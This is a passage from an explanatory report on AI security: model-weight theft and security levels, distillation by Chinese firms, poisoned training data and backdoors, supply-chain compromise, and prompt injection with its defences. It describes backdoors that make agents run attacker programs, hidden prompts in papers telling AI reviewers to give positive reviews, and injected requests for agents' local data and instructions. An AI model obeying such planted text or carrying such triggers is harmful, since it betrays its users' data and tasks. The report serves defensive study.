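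This probably explains some of the disagreement among RAND's experts about limiting output. Some thought it would be extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought it would be ineffective and would ruin legitimate work. How well limits work and how much they disrupt depend heavily on whether the model serves the public.

A thief could also go unnoticed for the 93 days the copy would take, since RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Stretching the copy to three years would require lowering the cap from 1 megabit per second to about 85 kilobits per second. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could store each parameter in half a byte and finish in 46 days. If a company keeps the model in four enclaves, each with its own 1-megabit limit, a thief inside all four could copy the full-size model in 23 days by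 taking a quarter from each. The company therefore has to count its total outgoing capacity and monitor how it is used, as the draft also recommends.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves go by encrypted disk, so the people who handle the disks and keys become as important to security as the network. The limit also does not stop an employee from remembering how the model was built, or a rival from training its own model on answers that leave the enclave legitimately. It does not stop an intruder from tampering with the weights where they are, or from using the model inside the enclave and sending out only the results, since even the lowest limit would let a few pages through in seconds.

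### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not independently verify this, in a summary that The Jerusalem Post published as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

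*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of companies' internal models, had already put frontier developers at roughly SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the two are "not even fully" at SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match how they talk about risk. She thought they could do much more and should be required to.

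Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 cannot be seen from outside, such as how many people can access the weights and whether their interface lets them copy the file. But an outsider could miss weaknesses as easily as good defences, so the objection makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low.

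Anthropic's statements don't suggest that the true level is much higher. According to Faisal, the company says in its August 2026 risk report that its security is not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, or more capable. It places sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also says that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard.

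RAND never meant SL3 to stop states that use new zero-days, so Anthropic can leave them out and remain consistent with SL3. Leaving out sophisticated insiders is harder to reconcile with SL3, whose definition includes insider threats. If a "sophisticated" insider is an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has trained and equipped, that person arguably belongs in a higher category. But if the term means a skilled engineer with a grudge, Anthropic is conceding that it falls short of SL3, and the anonymous sources were about right.

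The companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they have been recruiting from US intelligence, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes this sort of experience, since few people with careers in ordinary corporate security have dealt with a foreign intelligence service. But recruitment is one of the faster steps, and new data centres and chips will take years.

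### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably by 2024. Its examples are a language model from Meta, which appeared online in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, which leaked in early 2024. People usually describe both as leaks rather than thefts, but a leak also defeats a developer's efforts to keep its model private.

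In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found no confirmed theft of model weights. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed one since. The closest case in 2026 is at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers.

Fireworks discovered on October 6 that someone was using its internal credentials, and at first saw no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders used the provider to reach the company's development machines the next day and ran an unauthorised job there. On November 9, Fireworks updated its notice to say that the intruders had reached secrets, parts of datasets and incomplete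 model weights belonging to a few customers, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

The intruders seem to have wanted access to AI models rather than the weights. 杨 describes a financially motivated group that aimed to steal this access and resell it, leaving the victims to pay the computing bill. Incomplete weights from a handful of customers are also very different from a finished frontier model. Still, a fairly ordinary criminal group reached model weights through a supplier's supplier. This is one of RAND's nine groups of routes, and a developer can't close it alone.

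The lack of a confirmed theft at a frontier developer is hard to interpret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, a state that succeeded would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim may have commercial reasons to do the same. The public record in December 2026 could look the same even if a leading intelligence service had taken a model in 2025. The record is better evidence about criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they steal. It suggests that they have not yet obtained a finished frontier model.

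### Whether a developer could keep out a leading state

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation, which would make the top of RAND's scale unattainable. They can point to a long list of victims that had strong reasons to be careful, including several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. On the same day as the report about OpenAI and Anthropic, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. (China has historically denied accusations of this kind, and Reuters could not verify this report either.) If the CIA can't keep such attackers out, a company whose staff want to work from laptops may have little chance of doing so.

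Other interviewees took the opposite view, that the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker. Under either view, a company has no reason to pay for SL4 or SL5.

RAND partly agreed with the pessimists. It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not currently protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. That judgment does not cover disconnected systems with purpose-built hardware, which is the approach that Thiergart and colleagues take. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, titled his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, but he said in it that he thinks the problem is solvable with some work.

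Security doesn't have to be perfect to prevent most thefts. By RAND's definitions, the top cyber-capable states can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but the most capable states carry out only a handful of OC5 operations. If a developer reached SL4, a state would have to choose between the developer's model and some other top-priority target, and the many states with no OC5 capability would probably be shut out. Pessimists are therefore right to doubt any promise that a model is theft-proof, but their argument is a poor reason not to move from SL3 to SL4.

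Encryption and disconnected networks don't help much if someone with legitimate access works for an attacker, and intelligence services have long experience in recruiting such people. Two-person rules make this harder because the attacker has to recruit a second person. But the SL5 draft acknowledges that companies may need government involvement to vet staff well enough, and so far nobody has shown that companies can do it on their own.

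### Whether theft matters if open-weight models soon catch up

The weights may also not be worth so much trouble to protect. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the gap in AI capability between China and the United States. If anyone will be able to download a comparable model a few months after a theft, the thief gains only those months. The developer would then have put up with slower research, awkward buildings and unhappy staff only to delay access to capabilities that were going to become widely available anyway.

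For older models, this is a good argument. RAND itself says there is no point in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, and much the same is true once an equally capable model is public. A developer would be wasting money if it still protected three-year-old weights at SL5.

For the newest models, a few months can matter a great deal. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer might use those months to let software makers repair the flaws before criminals have a similar model. A theft on the first day would remove that head start. A few months would matter even more in the situation that Thiergart and colleagues consider, in which a model does most of the work of building its successor. A state that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research, and might no longer be behind by the time an open-weight equivalent appeared.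 An equivalent might also never appear, because companies choose whether to release their weights and could stop if the models became valuable enough or their governments objected.

A limit on outgoing data is also more useful because open-weight developers catch up, and a thief gains nothing if copying a model takes longer than the rest of the world needs to match it. If open-weight developers took six months to match the trillion-parameter model above, a 1-megabit-per-second cap would still let a thief finish copying it about three months before they did. At half a megabit per second, the copy would take about 185 days and finish at about the same time as the open-weight version came out.

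## Copying a model's abilities or methods without taking its weights

A cap on outgoing data protects model weights because the file is so large, but a research method may be simple enough to explain in a half-hour call. A transcript of that call, perhaps 4,500 words, would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second limit in about a quarter of a second. People with only a customer's account can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training another model on the answers.

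### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

In July 2026, RAND followed its report on model weights with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. It might be a new architecture, a cheap way to improve a model after its initial training, or a trick for running a finished model faster. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

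These insights can save a rival a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of methods could therefore get the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. The rival would still need chips, data and good engineers, whereas a thief with stolen weights can run the model straight away. But a stolen method can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have used it to make all their later models more useful.

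A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so encrypting the code isn't enough to protect it. The recipe is also harder to protect if many people need it for their work or if outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Even the most valuable insights can be hard to protect. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

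### Forty-four routes to an insight

The new report uses the same nine groups of attack routes as the weights report. It takes 38 routes from that report and adds six, but it divides some of the older routes differently, so the number in each group has changed.

| Group | Routes to weights | Routes to insights | What matters for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Researchers' own machines hold code and notes |
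| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | One login may open many documents |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 | Flaws in the login system or exposure of its secrets |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | 2 | Misconfigured systems and spare copies |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | 5 | New: poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | New: former employees, and drawing information out of people in conversation |
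| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | New: surveillance from outside and from inside |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | New: reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Suppliers, outside code and front companies |

The groups for human intelligence, unusual access and physical access contain 25 of the 44 routes, compared with 15 of 38 for weights. A glimpse of a screen may show a thief an entire method, but it is at best a step towards a bigger operation to steal weights.

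The experts RAND consulted considered human intelligence the most pressing threat, including what employees accidentally reveal at conferences. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because doing so depends more on the defender's carelessness than the attacker's skill. Security staff at frontier developers raised a newer worry, that an internal coding assistant with access to all the company's code might reveal restricted work to employees not authorized to see it.

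### The five insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level adds measures to those of the level below it and to those for weights at the same level. A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its methods, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

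| Level | Main measures it adds for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, monitoring of important devices | Very little |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels, separate non-disclosure agreements, screening of new hires, no personal devices | Noticeable |
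| ISL4 | Disconnected networks, two-person access, soundproof rooms, review of publications, travel rules, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere | Severe |
| ISL5 | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment | Work resembles a secret government programme |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. At ISL3 the company names its compartments and keeps a list of who may access each. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired should learn about only one area.

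Measures to protect research methods could slow a developer enough that it loses its lead even if nothing is stolen. Research often advances when somebody combines ideas from two areas, but at ISL5 the person who would have combined them may not be allowed to know both. Researchers also expect to publish, travel and talk to people elsewhere. At ISL4 they would have to submit papers and social media posts for review, report certain relationships, and work remotely only from approved locations. Strict vetting would probably shrink the pool of recruits too, since many AI researchers are foreign nationals and others would prefer an employer that let them publish.

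RAND's experts generally agreed that strict security is expensive, and most agreed that it is needed against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. People from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of measures such as soundproofing, which people from the intelligence community mostly considered essential. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than the harm that security measures might do to research.

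Spending years on a shielded building to protect an insight makes no sense if rivals are likely to discover it independently within months. Such a building makes more sense for a company that expects a steady supply of important secrets, for example because its models have begun to do much of its research. RAND takes no position on which insights developers should protect and which they should publish.

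### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires similar abilities. Someone distilling a model sends the teacher a large set of questions and stores the answers. They may discard bad answers, for instance by running programs the teacher wrote and keeping only those that work. They then train the student to give the stored answers to the same questions. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones that cost less to run.

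In distillation, the student model mainly learns what the questions put to the teacher cover, and gains little in other abilities. Answers to a million programming problems can teach it to program, and records of the teacher using tools can help it work as an agent. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because it includes the steps as well as the result. Distillation does not reveal the teacher's weights or training recipe. A weak student may copy the teacher's style without becoming as reliable. The student learns the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests only if the collector includes them in the training data, so it can acquire an ability without learning to refuse dangerous uses of it.

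Buying a model's answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model from scratch. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens would cost $50,000 and ten billion would cost $500,000.

But distillation replaces only part of that work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. US agencies have since said that the $5.6 million also excludes the cost of data obtained through improper distillation. If both points are right, $5.6 million is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend.

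### The warning of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six companies based in China of distilling American models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. The table combines details from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

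| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges, and 18 American models in all, used for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted written-out reasoning and attempted prompt injection against Claude Code |
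| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also said that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. A token count can't establish this much stronger claim, because it measures how much a company collected, not how much its models improved as a result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government. They said it was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it directed them.

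Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reported that none of the six companies had replied to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The next day, China's commerce ministry called them groundless, accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry also said that distillation was common practice worldwide, including among American companies.

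The ministry had replied similarly in July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both statements could be true, but the second doesn't address the agencies' objection to the disguised accounts and the evasion of restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate.

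On the day of the warning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us". A company that only copied would stay behind the companies it copied. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, quoted by Lawfare, its V4 model is about three to six months behind the frontier. But a company can catch up by distilling and then add its own research. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, further training doesn't require a teacher model.

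### Defences, and customers the developer can't see

A developer can check who is opening an account and look for queries unlike a normal customer's, such as thousands of similar questions that cover a subject systematically. Collectors get around simple limits by spreading the work across many accounts. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes an April 2026 White House memo that mentions tens of thousands of proxy accounts. If a collector divides 10 million questions among 20,000 accounts over 180 days, each account asks fewer than three questions a day. No sensible limit on a single account would catch that, so the developer has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar wording.

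Developers can also hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary. According to The Next Web's description of the agencies' advisory, collectors get around this by asking the model, after it answers, to make up an account of its thinking. This account may not match what the model actually did, but it can still be useful training material. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from modifying a conversation's history, which had been one way to extract reasoning. Hiding reasoning also keeps it from honest customers, who may want to see how a model reached its conclusion.

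More controversially, the agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to find out. If such a customer were using the model to check code or medical records, the developer would be damaging the integrity of its own service.

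All these defences work badly when the developer doesn't know who its customer is. The agencies described requests that pass through cloud providers, through aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models and may remove identifying data, and through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, the traffic moved automatically to another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Someone who buys a finished collection of answers never sends the developer a query, so the developer has nothing to detect at the time of the purchase. It can require its resellers to check their customers, and it can share information with other developers, as the agencies recommended. Sharing information may help developers identify a collector whose activity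 looks unremarkable to each of them separately.

Some signs suggest that the defences are having an effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in late November that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American rules on overseas data centres, were delaying releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The two causes are hard to separate. Moonshot expects that its usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also noted that wider distillation could make chip restrictions less effective, since developers can draw on their American rivals' abilities.

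### Theft, breach of contract or competition

A developer can be a victim of theft even though it still has its model, because a company whose trade secrets are stolen still has those too. The accused has a better defence in arguing that the developer sold the answers. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and an answer is hard to call secret when any customer can buy it for a few cents. Hidden reasoning is different because the developer deliberately withheld it. Of the alleged conduct, tricking a model into outputting that reasoning most resembles theft.

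Breach of contract fits the rest better, and the agencies said that the companies had violated American developers' terms of use. If companies used false identities to get around a ban, they also deceived the developers. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that buys answers from a reseller may not have agreed to the developer's terms. Even if a company did agree, an American developer may find it hard to enforce a judgment in China.

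China's argument that this is ordinary competition has some force. Fortune reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, so Thinking Machines did not need to hide its identity. The charge of double standards is harder for American developers to answer because, as CyberScoop noted, authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for allegedly training on their work illegally. A developer that defends learning from other people's books without permission has a weak case against others learning from its model's answers, though it can still object to their use of fake accounts.

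The distinction determines what a government can do. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but according to Zhou, the United States had not put Chinese model developers on its Entity List over distillation by mid-October. The list restricts exports to the organisations it names. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argued for it. Sanctions could reach a company that never signed a developer's contract, but officials would still need evidence of where its training data came from, which is difficult to get when resellers have removed the records.

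## Tampering with AI systems and turning them against their users

Tampering leaves the owner with a model they can no longer rely on, whereas theft and distillation leave the original model working as before. People can tamper with an AI system during training, while its parts pass through suppliers, or while it works for a user.

| Stage | What the attacker controls | What changes | Who bears the harm | How someone might notice |
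|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Some of the text a developer collects, such as web pages | The weights | Anyone who uses the model, or only those who set off a hidden trigger | Strange behaviour in use, but seldom ordinary tests |
| Supply | A software package, a downloadable model or a service that relays requests | The surrounding software, the weights or the answers | Every customer of that supplier | A failed signature check, or a stranger using a planted password |
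| Use | An email, web page or document that an agent reads | What the agent does next | The agent's user, and anyone whose data it can reach | Logged actions that the user's request doesn't explain |

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The attacker may not have to break into anything, because developers take much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from the public web. Some attackers want to spread falsehoods. Rescorla cites Russia's "Pravda" network, which publishes large amounts of disinformation for AI developers to pick up. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input.

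*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes with the size of the model. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

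Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer.

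The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in a user's own request, the attack worked on 13.1 percent of test requests for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. It worked on only 10.5 percent for the largest model when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

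Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if it issued the command even once, so these percentages are higher than the rate per try. If every request carried the same risk, a rate of about 8 percent per try would produce the 92.7 percent. That is still alarming for a product with many users, since the attacker needs only some of them to trigger the backdoor.

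The low number of documents in the first study doesn't carry over directly to the second. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model in the second study issued the command on 1.4 percent of requests, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with model size, but their largest model was far smaller. Neither study shows how many documents it would take to plant a harmful action in a frontier model.

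The main defence at this stage is data provenance, which means recording where training data came from and preferring sources the developer has reason to trust. It lets a developer leave out anonymous web pages or remove a source that turns out to be bad. But strangers can edit some trusted sources. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of one widely used training set. That is more than twice the share that Hu and colleagues poisoned. Filters can remove some of the poisoned documents that get through, but they would have to catch nearly all of them, and the documents can look like ordinary prose.

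### Finding planted behaviour in a finished model

A developer can't rely on ordinary tests to reveal a backdoor. The largest poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiment averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. Without the trigger, they almost never issued the attacker's command.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years looking for better methods. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main ones. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion starts from the bad behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. This was arguably more successful, but it needs a lot of computing power, and a large language model has far too many possible inputs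 to search.

Finding a weakness in a model doesn't prove sabotage, because models also develop weaknesses that nobody planted. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses too. If an inspector does find a backdoor, nobody knows how to remove it completely without harming the model's normal performance. An organisation that can't go back to a clean earlier version may have to either keep using a model it distrusts or stop using it.

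For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test what an inspector could find with the weights but not the training data. They assumed the inspector knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Three automated searches never found the planted trigger. Trying candidate words one at a time found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates. A real inspector would have to guess the trigger, which is much harder if it is a topic or a writing style.

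Hughes and colleagues also noticed that poisoning could make a model unusually easy to jailbreak in general. This effect seems more useful in practice, because an inspector who never finds the trigger can still notice it and suspect poisoning.

### Compromised suppliers

Most organisations that use AI download or rent a model rather than train their own, and connect it to their data with other people's software. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this. An attacker who compromises one supplier may reach all its customers, as happened with the tampered software libraries that affected OpenAI in March and May 2026.

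Customers who download a model can test it, but they can't tell from the weights what it was trained to do. Renting a model makes testing less reliable because, as Rescorla points out, the company hosting it can change it at any time and can even make it behave differently for one targeted user.

Customers may not know which companies handle their requests. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake credentials. Strangers visited the addresses and used the credentials (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). Dragos found evidence that attackers had compromised some providers and that companies selling access through marketplaces had read prompts without permission. Customers can't estimate the likelihood of a leak from the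 two million figure, because it counts all the prompts sent, not just those that leaked.

Dragos detected a loss of confidentiality, but a company that relays a request may also be able to tamper with the answer on its way back. If the customer is running an agent, the altered answer could contain an instruction to delete a file.

Digital signatures protect against some kinds of tampering. A developer can sign a finished model file or software build, and the customer's computer then checks that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't show that the file was safe when the developer signed it, so a model with a backdoor from its training data would pass the check. Signatures also depend on the signing key staying secret.

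Customers who rent a model never receive a file to check, but some services run on hardware that can prove to them what software it is running. Rescorla notes that this proof can't show that a secret model gives correct answers, and that most commercial versions of the hardware fail against an attacker with physical access to the machine.

### Why prompt injection resists a patch

An attacker can carry out prompt injection by planting text that the model will read, without access to the training data or to a supplier. In 2025, a researcher found hidden prompts in 18 scientific papers on a preprint site. Some of the prompts told any AI reviewer to give a positive review, though Rescorla says it is unclear how well they worked. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026, criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents.

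Established companies have used the technique too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. This was part of the company's anti-abuse measures, and it said it would stop. An agent that obeyed would have given away information its user had not agreed to share.

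Programmers have largely solved a problem that looks similar. Older websites often built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would run as a command. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers fixed it by sending the command first, with a gap for the visitor's text. The database then treats anything in the gap as data, even if it looks like a command.

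Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the fix works because database commands follow a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar. A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email as one stream, and developers train it to follow instructions that may appear anywhere in that stream. Markers between the parts help, but the model can still mistake part of the email for an instruction. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

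A developer can train a model to ignore a particular malicious message, but an attacker can reword it. NCSC's *prompt injection is not sql injection* therefore suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. On that view, defenders should limit what the model has the authority to do.

### How well models resist

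Developers have made models much harder to fool, at least with older attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer attacks would work. The team at Google DeepMind wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated purposes. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text in the booking system's reply to make the agent record blood pressure readings in a health tracker. The attacker's goals did not have to be harmful, because the team was testing whether a model would stick to its user's task, not whether it could recognise a harmful request.

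The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood them in one scenario.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario when weaker Gemini models attacked it, but in only 87 scenarios when it attacked itself. A model that looks safe today may therefore do worse once attackers have better models.

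The results probably exaggerate the danger to users of Google products, because the team switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. An attacker who sends a single hostile email also doesn't get 320 scored attempts, though they could practise on their own account first.

Many older tests used a fixed list of attacks, so a low failure rate on them is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps trying. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let up to 50 percent of attacks through once the attacker could adjust to them.

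### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, some designers use ordinary software outside the model to do it. The software labels each piece of information as trusted or untrusted and blocks important actions that depend on untrusted text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, one such system, CaMeL, completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. None of the types of injection it was designed to stop succeeded.

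That is a large gain for a small loss, but the labels have to be right. If someone pastes a stranger's message into their own request, the software will probably treat the whole request as trusted. Some jobs also require an agent to act on untrusted text. If a user wants every meeting invitation in their email added to a calendar, the senders have to be able to influence the calendar.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when the labels fail. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that makes agent-security tools, tested Progent, a program that checks each action against a list of permissions before the agent can take it. They used a small open-weight model on banking, workplace chat and office tasks, and ran the test three times.

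| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% and 1.9% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% and 10.8% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% and 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Progent's value varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. In banking, it stopped nine attacks in ten without reducing the work done. In office work, it halved the agent's usefulness and prevented no attacks, because the undefended agent had ignored them all. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

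An attack written to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues admit that this low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, since they tried only one kind. Their test also left out attacks that use only permitted actions. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email without breaking any rule.

An agent can ask a person for approval before it takes an action with serious consequences, such as a payment or a deletion. This works best when such requests are rare. Someone who has to approve 50 harmless actions a day will probably stop reading the requests, and an attacker can try to make a harmful one look like the rest. Relatively few of the experiments reviewed in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* deal with attacks that exploit the relationship between a person and an agent, so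 there is little evidence about how often approval would fail.

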